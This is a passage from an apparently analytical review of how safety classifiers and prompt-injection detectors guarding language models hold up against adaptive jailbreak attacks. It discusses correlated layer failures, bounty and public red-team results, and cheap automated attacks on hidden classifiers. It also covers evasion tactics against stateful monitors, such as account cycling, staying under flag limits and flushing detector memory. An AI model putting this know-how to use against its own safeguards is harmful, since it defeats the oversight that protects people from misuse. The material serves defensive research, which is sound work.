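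A serious objection to the first premise is that a safety classifier judges content the attacker needs to keep, whereas the 2017 detectors had to find traces of manipulation, which an attacker can remove. If an attacker removes the usable information about a weapon from an answer, the answer passes the classifier but is harmless. While that information remains, the classifier has something to recognise. Disguising content can also make the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that split up requests and disguised answers, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one and 49% under the other.

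The objection is right that content is harder to remove than a faint pattern in the border pixels. But the first networks fooled by adversarial examples also judged content. A classifier that tells pandas from gibbons doesn't look for manipulation, yet an adversarial change to a picture of a panda changed its label even though the panda was still visible. Tramèr's theorem also doesn't support the idea that classifying is easier than detecting, since it shows that robust classification is at least as hard as robust detection at twice the distance. Disguising a text may likewise change a classifier's score while leaving the content intact.

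The errors also show up in ordinary tests. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers were part of a system that refused over 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques absent from the classifiers' training, while the guarded model alone refused 14%. Up to 5% still got past, even though the attacks were static. A classifier that detected only help with weapons would not have flagged a quarter of the graduate-level chemistry exam questions, so the scores must partly depend on features that merely accompany harm, such as technical vocabulary, which an attacker can change without removing the harm.

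Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so better models should narrow the gap, though they may not close it while the guarded model is more capable than the classifier. Operators prefer small classifiers because the classifier checks every exchange, but a small one can miss a meaning that the guarded model understands. Anthropic's rule about unintelligible text can be seen as a way to make up for this, and so can its probe, which uses the guarded model's own activations. Even so, testers found at least one serious weakness in each of the four designs in the 2026 comparison.

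So the premise holds, but it is weaker than it may sound. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama Guard let through 95% of the harmful questions in Bengali, but the model it guarded gave a fully harmful answer to only 4% of them, with or without the classifier. Nearly all of the classifier's errors on these questions were useless to an attacker because the guarded model did not fail on the same inputs.

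## Whether one input can fool the model and its classifier together

The Bengali questions show that a classifier can fail often without joint evasion being common. The separate failure rates of the classifier and the guarded model are not enough to calculate how often one input fools both.

### Three conditions at once

Let $q$ be the harmful request that the attacker wants answered, $x$ the prompt that the attacker actually sends, and $m(x)$ the guarded model's answer. If the system has an input classifier with score $s_{\text{in}}$ and an output classifier with score $s_{\text{out}}$, joint evasion requires

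$$s_{\text{in}}(x)<\tau_{\text{in}},\qquad s_{\text{out}}(m(x))<\tau_{\text{out}},\qquad H(q,m(x))\ge h$$

where $\tau_{\text{in}}$ and $\tau_{\text{out}}$ are the two thresholds, $H$ measures how much harmful help the answer gives with $q$, and $h$ is the least that would satisfy the attacker. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, define the task in much the same way. They judge the answer against the original request $q$ and not against the prompt $x$, since otherwise an attacker could "succeed" by asking an innocent question and getting a good answer. The guarded model needs no condition of its own, because a refusal fails the third one.

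| Prompt | Passes the input classifier | Answer passes the output classifier | Answer gives what $q$ sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain request | no | not reached | not reached |
| A heavy disguise that the model misreads | yes | yes | no |
| A light disguise that the model understands | yes | no | yes |
| Joint evasion | yes | yes | yes |

Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. Disguising a request more heavily makes it harder for the input classifier to recognise, but may also make the guarded model's answers worse. Under one such attack, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions fell by more than half.

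An output classifier is harder to fool than an input classifier. A prompt only has to ask for harmful information, so the attacker can word it in many ways, but the answer has to contain the information. The second and third conditions therefore apply to the same text, and both can hold only if the classifier mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one. Carlini and Wagner could put an image classifier and its detector into one loss because both take the attacker's pixels as input. The attacker's prompt affects an output classifier's score only through the answer, which the model generates token by token, often with some randomness, so a small change to the prompt can change the score unpredictably.

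An exchange classifier reads the prompt as well as the output, which gives it more context than an output classifier but also exposes it to text the attacker wrote. McKenzie and colleagues did not give their second classifier the prompt, because a prompt that fooled the input classifier might also have fooled an exchange classifier. Anthropic did include the prompt in 2026, and in its tests with human attackers the extra context helped more than the extra exposure hurt.

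### Multiplying the layers

Suppose 10% of attempts would get a harmful answer from the model alone and 5% get past the classifier. If the two fail independently, $0.10\times0.05=0.005$, so only 0.5% of attempts succeed. Adding more independent layers soon makes this fraction tiny. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses whether real safeguards tend to fail together, and gives an example in which independent safeguards all fail with a probability of one in ten billion.

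The 0.5% is the chance for a single attempt. If the attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.005)^{1000}\approx 0.993$$

The attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts. To keep that chance to 1% over 1,000 attempts, the system would have to stop all but about one attempt in 100,000.

This formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is only partly true. If a system always responds to a prompt the same way, sending that prompt 1,000 times is no better than sending it once. The formula fits an attacker who keeps trying different prompts.

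The layers' errors may be correlated too. For two layers that face the same input, and that let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the attempts, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share that gets through both:

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. With failure rates of 10% and 5%, the square root is about 0.065, so even a modest correlation adds more than the original 0.5%.

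| Correlation $\rho$ | Attempts that pass both layers | Attempts for an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.17% | about 400 |
| 0 | 0.5% | 139 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 60 |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 28 |
| 0.69, the highest possible | 5% | 14 |

In the first row, the layers tend to fail on different attempts, for example because the disguises that fool the classifier confuse the model rather than fool it. In the last row, every attempt that fools the classifier also fools the model.

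The calculation changes again if the attacker can choose inputs. Suppose that nine of ten kinds of prompt never work and the tenth works 5% of the time. Someone who uses all ten equally succeeds in 0.5% of attempts and needs 139 attempts for an even chance of success. Someone who notices which kind gets furthest and keeps to it needs only 14 attempts of that kind. Like a true positive rate, both $p_1$ and $\rho$ are averages over a collection of prompts, and the attacker can use prompts outside that collection.

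### Errors that the layers share

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when they tried to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program. They assumed the versions would fail on different inputs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports that John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption and measured how it failed. It also cites a finding that when two language models from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often than not.

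With safety classifiers, the overlap appears even when nobody is attacking. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, with the same intent stated indirectly, directly or bluntly. The 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones. The model and the classifier both seem to rely on blunt wording as a sign of harm, so the classifier is weakest on the requests the model is most likely to answer.

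Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more indirectly. To check whether the indirect requests were simply milder ones that the model was right to answer, Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original requests. For 86% of the 344 requests, both graders found at least one harmful answer.

Adding monitors barely helped. Karne tested four text classifiers and three monitors that read the model's activations, and set each to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Of the 21 pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The best single monitor, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344 requests. The best pair missed 108, but it flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when set to that rate. All seven monitors together missed 184 when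 limited to flagging 1% of harmless prompts. Each monitor in a group uses up some of the permitted false alarms, so each has to be set to flag fewer prompts than it would alone.

Karne also altered the activations of Qwen3Guard, a classifier built on Alibaba's Qwen3 model, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard had flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. It flagged 100% of them after Karne added the average difference in activations between indirect and blunt wording. When that difference was computed from harmless requests instead, it flagged 96%, which suggests that the classifier was reacting largely to tone.

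Training can remove part of this weakness. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of directness, the classifier caught 89% of a held-out set of indirect requests that Gemma had answered, up from 24%. But its false alarm rate on harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer program, rose from 0.4% to 9%. All the text classifiers in these tests checked only the prompt, so an output classifier might have caught some of the harmful answers.

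Alotaibi and Ahmed studied whether safeguards fail on the same requests under attack. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training, and ran an automated search against each one separately for 100 harmful requests. The guard classifier blocked nearly everything, but any two of the others tended to fail on the same requests, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguard also had a correlation of 0.62. Most of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others. When the researchers adjusted for this difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

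So the experiment gives no sign that particular safeguards share a design flaw. This is little reassurance to an operator, since harmful answers get out whether safeguards fail together because of a shared flaw or because of easy requests. The correlations also can't be used in the formula above, because the search adapted its prompts to each safeguard. Two safeguards could therefore fail on the same request but on different prompts, and each might have caught the prompt that fooled the other.

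Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the only way to measure how well a system resists attack is to attack the whole system. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, their estimate from separate measurements of the parts was lower than the actual success rate of attacks on the whole system. They also predicted that the whole system would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%.

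### Detectors of prompt injection

Four of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked are detectors placed in front of a model. The team cites the 2017 attack on image detectors to support the claim that an adversary can fool a classifier and its detector at the same time, and reports the same pattern for text. The paper appeared in October 2025 and is on the programme of the USENIX Security 2026 conference.

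All four detectors look for prompt injection. The team tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out office tasks with tools such as email, while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. The attack succeeds if the agent follows these instructions. The attacker had no access to the detectors' weights but received a confidence score and verdict after each attempt. A language model used this feedback to write new attempts, up to 800 for each scenario.

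The team puts success above 90% against three of the detectors and at 71% against PIGuard when the agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The detailed results, rounded to whole numbers, also cover OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 Mini:

| Detector | Static attack, Gemini | Adaptive attack, Gemini | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
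| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard gave the most protection, but the agent completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it, so some of that protection may come from blocking too much. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion by the same amount and gave far less protection. Its attack success rates leave out some scenarios, which is why the rate for GPT-5 Mini can be higher than with no detector. Prompt Guard made no difference with GPT-5 Mini.

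Layers did add some protection in several cases. With PIGuard in front of GPT-5 Mini, the attack failed in about half the scenarios. The team believes a larger budget would overcome this but did not test it. With Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 without a detector to between 21 and 46 with one, counting only the scenarios in which the search succeeded. The detectors made the attack roughly two to four times as long, a far smaller increase than would be expected if the layers were independent.

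Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know which defence, if any, was in place. Most submissions failed, and only about 1% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Guard in front of it, but as a group the participants beat every challenge.

Of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the participants beat all 29 and the search beat 69%. The comparison favours people, because a scenario counted as beaten if any participant beat it, while the search had only one run. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is therefore better evidence of what many attackers can do together than of human skill. It also shows that people may beat a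 defence that an automated search cannot, whereas the best attacks on image detectors were all computer programs.

These results do not carry over directly to classifiers of harmful content, which look for requests that are harmful whoever makes them, such as a request for help with a weapon. A planted instruction to send an email, by contrast, is harmless in itself and counts as an attack only because the wrong person gave it. A detector of planted instructions therefore has to recognise manipulation, much as the image detectors of 2017 did, and it often can't tell a planted instruction from a genuine one without flagging ordinary messages.

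### Classifiers of harmful content

Static tests already show large gaps in open content classifiers. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard on 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, and it blocked 72%. When they put the same prompts through three known transformations, it blocked 50% of those wrapped in a role-playing template, 20% of those embedded in program code and 12% of those in encoded form. *TRACE* also found that guard models remain vulnerable to encoded prompts.

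These figures apply only to the classifier, because in this experiment Yang's team did not test whether a guarded model could decode the prompts and would answer them.

Adaptive tests include the model as well as the classifier. McKenzie and colleagues, from the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested an open system with input and output classifiers strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless queries. Static attacks succeeded on 0% of clearly harmful requests, while an adaptive attack succeeded on 71%.

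The guard classifier in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment did much better at first. It was an eight-billion-parameter model of the Llama Guard type that checked both prompts and answers. It cut the success rate of their main search from 74% without safeguards to 3%, even though the search took account of the classifier. None of the other six safeguards reduced the rate below 65%.

That search added sentences from a fixed pool and left the harmful request unchanged, so the classifier always received the original wording. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. As with the dropout detector for images, the first figure is low partly because the search was limited. But 19% is still far below 71%, and the two experiments differ in their models, classifiers and requests. The evidence so far shows that joint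 evasion of content classifiers is possible, and that its rate depends heavily on the system and the attack.

An attacker must also fool the model and the detector together when the detector reads the model's activations. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) raised the attack success rate against one such detector from a reported 0% to as much as 53%. Their best attack on the detector they designed to replace it reached only 7%, with 13 times as much computation, because getting an answer from the model conflicted with evading the detector.

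### Who stopped the attack

When an attack on a guarded system fails, either the classifier or the model may have stopped it, and a single success rate does not show which. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separate the two by counting. When the classifier blocks a prompt, it returns a fixed message and the model never sees the prompt. Evaluators can therefore count these messages exactly, then count the model's own refusals among the prompts that got through.

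The team placed WildGuard in front of two open models that accept both text and images. Of the 100 encoded attack prompts in each setting, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44. WildGuard accounted for 41% to 45% of the refusals. When the team let it read the plain request behind each encoded prompt, it blocked 98 of 100 and its share rose to 99%. No deployed classifier would have the plain request, but the team found that the test software of one existing defence supplies it automatically.

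The share fell to 0% when the team moved the request into a picture, which WildGuard cannot read. One of the guarded models still refused most of these requests on its own. The system built on that model refused 91 of 100 picture requests with a text-only classifier and all 100 with a classifier that reads images. The text-only classifier blocked none of them and the other blocked 99, although the refusal totals make the two systems look almost equally safe. Against a model that answers such requests more readily, the attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a classifier, about as often with a text-only one, and 2% of the time with the one that reads images.

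A classifier may block prompts that the model would have refused anyway, so its share of the refusals can overstate the harm it prevents. To measure the difference, evaluators have to run the same attacks without the classifier. In one of Zhang's settings, WildGuard blocked 30 of 100 prompts but lowered successful attacks only from 51 to 31. About ten of the prompts it blocked would have failed without it.

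Karne recommends judging classifiers only on the requests that the model would answer. Llama Guard 3 looks much weaker by that measure. Among the indirect requests, it flagged about 14 of the 340 that Gemma answered, compared with about 80 of the 307 that Gemma refused anyway.

### What the layers still stop

Defenders reply that a safeguard doesn't have to stop the best attackers to be useful. Nasr and colleagues accept this. They say detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks, which makes them a useful but limited part of a broader defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through, even if their errors are correlated. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3, adding the classifier reduces successful attempts from 10% to 2.5%.

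This offers less protection in practice when attackers share their methods, because someone who could never find a joint evasion can copy one that a more capable person has published, especially a universal jailbreak. The operator can respond by retraining the classifier on the published attack. Yang and colleagues built a small classifier that flags unfamiliar kinds of prompt and learns from them. It caught about 95% of jailbreak prompts of kinds it had not been trained to handle, and typically needed two rounds of updates to reach its best performance against a new attack. Those attacks did not adapt to the classifier, so the tests show how quickly it can learn to block a known attack, but not how long an attacker would take to find the next one.

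## What an attacker can learn from a classifier they cannot see

How long an attacker needs to find the next attack depends partly on how much they can learn about the classifier. Anthropic and OpenAI run their classifiers on their own servers and keep the weights and scores private. An attacker therefore cannot compute gradients, which Carlini and Wagner used against the image detectors, or use the confidence score from one attempt to guide the next, which Nasr's team did against the detectors of prompt injection. Because those attackers had this information, a defender could argue that their successes prove little about commercial systems.

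### What leaks anyway

A classifier's design is often public. Sharma and colleagues published their method and rules, which would help an attacker train a substitute classifier in the hope that inputs that fool it also fool the original.

Each query then reveals whether the system blocked the prompt. If it blocks a share $p$ of the attacker's prompts, one such result carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

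bits of information. The maximum is one bit, at $p=1/2$. If the system blocks one prompt in a hundred, the result is so predictable that it carries only 0.08 bits.

At one bit per query, nobody could copy a classifier with billions of weights, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, picking out one 100-token prompt from all the possible ones takes $100\times\log_2 50{,}000\approx 1{,}560$ bits, or about 1,560 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions. Real searches take far more queries, because nobody knows how to choose prompts that halve the possibilities every time. The calculation shows only that getting one bit per query doesn't, in principle, prevent an attacker from finding a prompt that works.

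Some systems reveal more than whether a request was blocked. When an output classifier stops an answer partway, the user sees where it stopped, and in an answer of up to 1,000 tokens that position can carry up to about ten bits of information. A fixed blocking message also reveals that the refusal came from the classifier rather than the guarded model. An operator can use the same wording for both kinds of refusal, but users can still tell whether they got an answer.

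Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, has published a proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets past them, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). The proof doesn't show how to find that prompt. Vassilev wants defenders to make the search require more resources than attackers have. By that standard, the useful evidence about a hidden classifier is how many hours, dollars and queries attackers needed to break it.

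### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic first tested the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Both of its classifiers were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, described the system's architecture to them, and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions it answered. The team counted 183 participants as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

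To define a break, the team had a model without safeguards answer each question and drew up a list of key points from its answers. A participant's answer passed if it scored at least half of that model's average. Participants could resubmit once, after learning which answers had passed. A universal jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions.

None of the 113 reports did, though nine passed on more than six questions. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five, but the best participant reached six by combining several reports. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so the results depend a good deal on which questions the evaluators picked.

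The paper's headline figure of over 3,000 hours is cautious. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. This estimate may be too high because the team adjusted the usage logs behind it to match the hours that participants said they had worked.

Many of the best reports exploited the grading more than they evaded the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that happened to include many of the listed points. Sharma's team believes that many of these answers scored much higher than their usefulness justified. That makes the prototype look stronger, but participants also had less reason to look for a real weakness, since they earned money as soon as an answer reached half the detail.

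The team also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against systems with fewer or more safeguards:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | about 14% |
| The same model with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The 16% in the first row is low because participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers. About five out of six of their prompts would not have produced an answer that counted as a success, even from a model with no safeguards. An improved set of classifiers did better in this replay and refused only about 1.7% of ordinary traffic, but no participant had tried to get past them.

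Sharma and colleagues used the best participant's result of six out of ten to estimate how much help an attacker would get with a many-step weapons project. If each step has a 60% chance of a detailed answer and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for 20 steps is $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.004%. Their model also allowed for partial answers, and they offer it only as an illustration. The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because a universal jailbreak works on one step after another.

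### Automated tests and a week in public

For the automated tests, the team used a different system, in which classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku guarded a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against chemical-weapons questions. The team chose ten questions and built jailbreak attempts for them using published techniques, its own earlier findings, and transformations such as ciphers and translations. It discarded any attempt that failed against a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it covered at least a quarter of the topics in the unguarded model's answers, including two distinct harmful ones, which was a lower bar than the human participants faced.

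Only 4.4% of these static attempts succeeded against the guarded system, although some were aimed at systems with classifiers. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the improved classifiers for a week. Participants had to get the model to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automated grader scored each attempt. Sharma and colleagues counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of the four, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another was a borderline case, because the attacker had to feed parts of the answer to the model to pass the last question. The other two did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

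Within a week, people had found what the automated tests had missed, even though the weights stayed private. But only four of the 339 participants did so, and these were people who had chosen to spend their time on this.

Anthropic notes that the contest was easier than real misuse in two ways. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real deployment, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers on whatever those users had found.

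### The 2026 versions

Cunningham and colleagues ran the same kind of test on four designs, again with eight questions and the half-detail standard. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning single attacks that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Guarded model | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
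| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Four of the attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each attack. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same after 100 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak.

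The ranking is plausible, but the counts are small. Even if the final system had been no more robust per query than the separate classifiers, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, assuming discoveries are independent and random. The team also changed the test for the two later systems by replacing four of the questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and giving testers practice questions with the scoring lists. Most of these changes should have helped the testers, which counts in favour of the later systems.

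A footnote about the cascade matters more than the differences in the table. It reports that no participant in the reward programme found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all the programme's questions, but that experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools. A reward programme therefore measures what its participants can do for the money on offer, and other attackers may be better equipped. Anthropic did report, however, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the final system.

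### What an automated attack costs

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an automated attack had defeated the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5, using only information about whether each query was blocked. The attack took 660,000 to 800,000 queries and cost a few hundred dollars for each system.

This shows that hiding a classifier's weights and scores is not enough to keep it safe, but not that anyone with a few hundred dollars could do the same. The companies had exempted AISI's accounts from bans. The automated search also solved only part of the problem of evading both the classifier and the model it guards, because people had found a separate jailbreak for the model. The few hundred dollars paid for the queries, while developing the method took months. The classifiers may also have been older than the final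 system in the table. In December 2025, Cunningham's team was still testing that system on Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything.

FAR.AI tested four newer models in July 2026 with a much simpler search, reported in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

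| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | above $14,200 |

FAR.AI rightly calls its standard a floor, because trying known techniques in new combinations falls far short of a search that adapts to the classifier. MirTesen's *British security institute finds serious vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), a second-hand account in Russian, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in one of the two models that FAR.AI's test did not break. If that is accurate, the zeros in the table reflect the limits of the search more than the strength of the models. The differences between companies are still large, and they matter because an attacker can take a refused request to another model.

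The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale rates ease of discovery and ease of deployment separately, each from zero to three. Separate ratings suit attacks like AISI's, which took months to develop but little money to run.

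### Flags and suspended accounts

AISI's attack needed about as many queries as all the testers together sent to the older, separate classifiers. A single account sending one query a minute would need more than a year to send that many. Each query cost less than a tenth of a cent, so the price would not stop anyone, but an operator would find the volume hard to miss. A classifier that checks each prompt separately does not use this information, whereas a system that also records what each account has sent can look for signs that someone is searching for a prompt that gets through.

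The simplest rule is to suspend an account after a fixed number of flags. Suppose an attack takes $N$ queries, the classifier flags a share $f$ of them, and the operator suspends an account at its $L$-th flag. The attacker then uses up

$$A=\frac{fN}{L}$$

accounts. Take an invented attack with 600,000 queries, a third of them flagged. It produces 200,000 flags, and with a limit of 20 the attacker goes through 10,000 accounts. If each account costs $2 to set up, that adds $20,000 to an attack that otherwise costs a few hundred.

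Honest users get flagged too. The table applies the same limits to an average user, with 0.05% of exchanges flagged, and to a chemist, with 3.4% flagged. Anthropic measured these percentages as refusal rates in tests of two different systems, so the comparison is only rough.

| Flags before suspension | Accounts the attacker uses up | Exchanges before an average user reaches the limit | Exchanges before a chemist does |
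|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40,000 | 10,000 | about 150 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 40,000 | about 590 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 | about 2,900 |

With a limit of 20 flags, a chemist who has 20 exchanges a day would lose the account within a month. The operator could have someone review each case first, or let flags expire. But if they expire after a day, an attacker with 1,000 accounts could stay just below the limit on all of them and finish in eleven days. A service that checks identities or payment cards is much better protected than one that asks only for an email address, because opening 1,000 accounts is harder. Even after a suspension, the attacker keeps what they have already learned.

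The rule does have one solid advantage, because an attacker can't learn from blocked prompts without getting some blocked. An attacker who keeps $p$ very low attracts few flags but, by the formula for $H(p)$, learns very little from each query and so needs many more queries.

### Query sequences in vision

Chen, Carlini and Wagner reasoned in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) that an attacker who sees only the label a classifier gives an image has to submit many nearly identical images to learn which changes move the image towards another label. A defender could detect that pattern even if no single image looked suspicious.

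Their detector stores each account's recent images in compressed form. For a new image $x$, it finds the 50 most similar stored images $x_1,\dots,x_{50}$ and computes the mean distance

$$d(x)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\|E(x)-E(x_i)\|_2$$

$E$ is a neural network that turns an image into a list of 256 numbers. The team trained it to give nearly the same numbers to an image and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy, and clearly different numbers to unrelated images. The detector flags $x$ if $d(x)$ falls below a threshold. The team set this threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images sent in random order.

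On CIFAR-10, two standard attacks still succeeded every time. One needed an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 flags, and the other needed 325,200 and set off 6,377. Both were flagged about once every 51 queries. Since the detector needs 50 stored images for a comparison and empties its store after a flag, it was catching the attacks almost as soon as it could. If the attacker loses an account with every flag, the attack with fewer queries uses up nearly 300 accounts for one adversarial image.

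Chen's team then attacked its own detector by disguising each image before sending it. Attacks that used simple disguises, such as a change in brightness, succeeded at most 55% of the time and still set off more than a hundred flags on average. Attacks that used a neural network trained to produce the disguises succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 flags.

They also worked out what it would cost to avoid flags altogether. An attacker who knew when a flag was coming could first push the old images out of the store with filler queries. With a store of 10,000 images and Google's price at the time of $1.50 per thousand queries, one adversarial image would cost about $1,500, compared with $20 without the detector.

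Chen and colleagues saw that suspensions also leak information. An attacker who notes which query gets an account closed learns up to about 5.6 bits about the detector per account. They thought this too slow to matter and suggested delaying the closure so that the attacker could not tell which query caused it.

They had underestimated how much the detector's responses reveal to an attacker. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) adapted standard attacks to adjust to the rejections and bans they received. Without this change, the attacks had a success rate close to 0% against the best detector. With it, they succeeded almost 100% of the time against all four detectors tested, including the one by Chen's team, while the detectors were running. One of the four, Blacklight, compares each image with those from every account, so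 opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker. Its designers had reported that no attack succeeded against it. The success rate stayed high when Feng's team modified the detectors in several ways. The team considered detectors that look at one account at a time trivial to break, because fake accounts cost almost nothing.

A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attack queries a stateful detector can catch at a given false alarm rate. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are harmless but could raise false alarms because they are nearly identical.

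For language models, this problem is probably worse. A company that sorts its customers' emails may send the same instructions thousands of times a day with only the email changed, so similar prompts are weak evidence of an attack. Flags are better evidence, because a blocked request about nerve agents is suspicious in itself, whereas an operator can't infer a user's intentions from an image labelled "truck". An operator can count blocked requests without comparing prompts. One image defence, Boundary Detection, also relies on counting. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, it flags accounts that send many images close to the classifier's boundary between two labels, because adversarial images tend to lie there.

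An attacker can succeed more often by adapting over repeated attempts against a defender that forgets each one. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack AI agents that treated every message as a new conversation. The attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on the first message and in 8.3% to 19.0% when they had 15 rounds to adapt. None of the agents had a memory, so the test doesn't show how much memory would reduce that gain. The results also may not apply to safety classifiers, which the test didn't include.

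Chen and colleagues identified a kind of attack that their detector could not detect, in which the attacker builds an adversarial image offline on a substitute network and submits it once. A copied jailbreak is similar, since the user who pastes it in sends few queries and may never trigger a flag. Monitoring accounts can catch the person searching for a universal jailbreak, but it is much less likely to catch the people who copy it afterwards.

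## Whether the differences between text and images help the defender

An attacker who alters a photograph works under different constraints from one who words a prompt. Some of the differences make attacks on text harder, and a defender could argue that the failures of image detectors in 2017 are therefore a poor guide to safety classifiers. Other differences give the attacker more freedom, or make it harder to measure how well a defence works.

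### No original to stay close to

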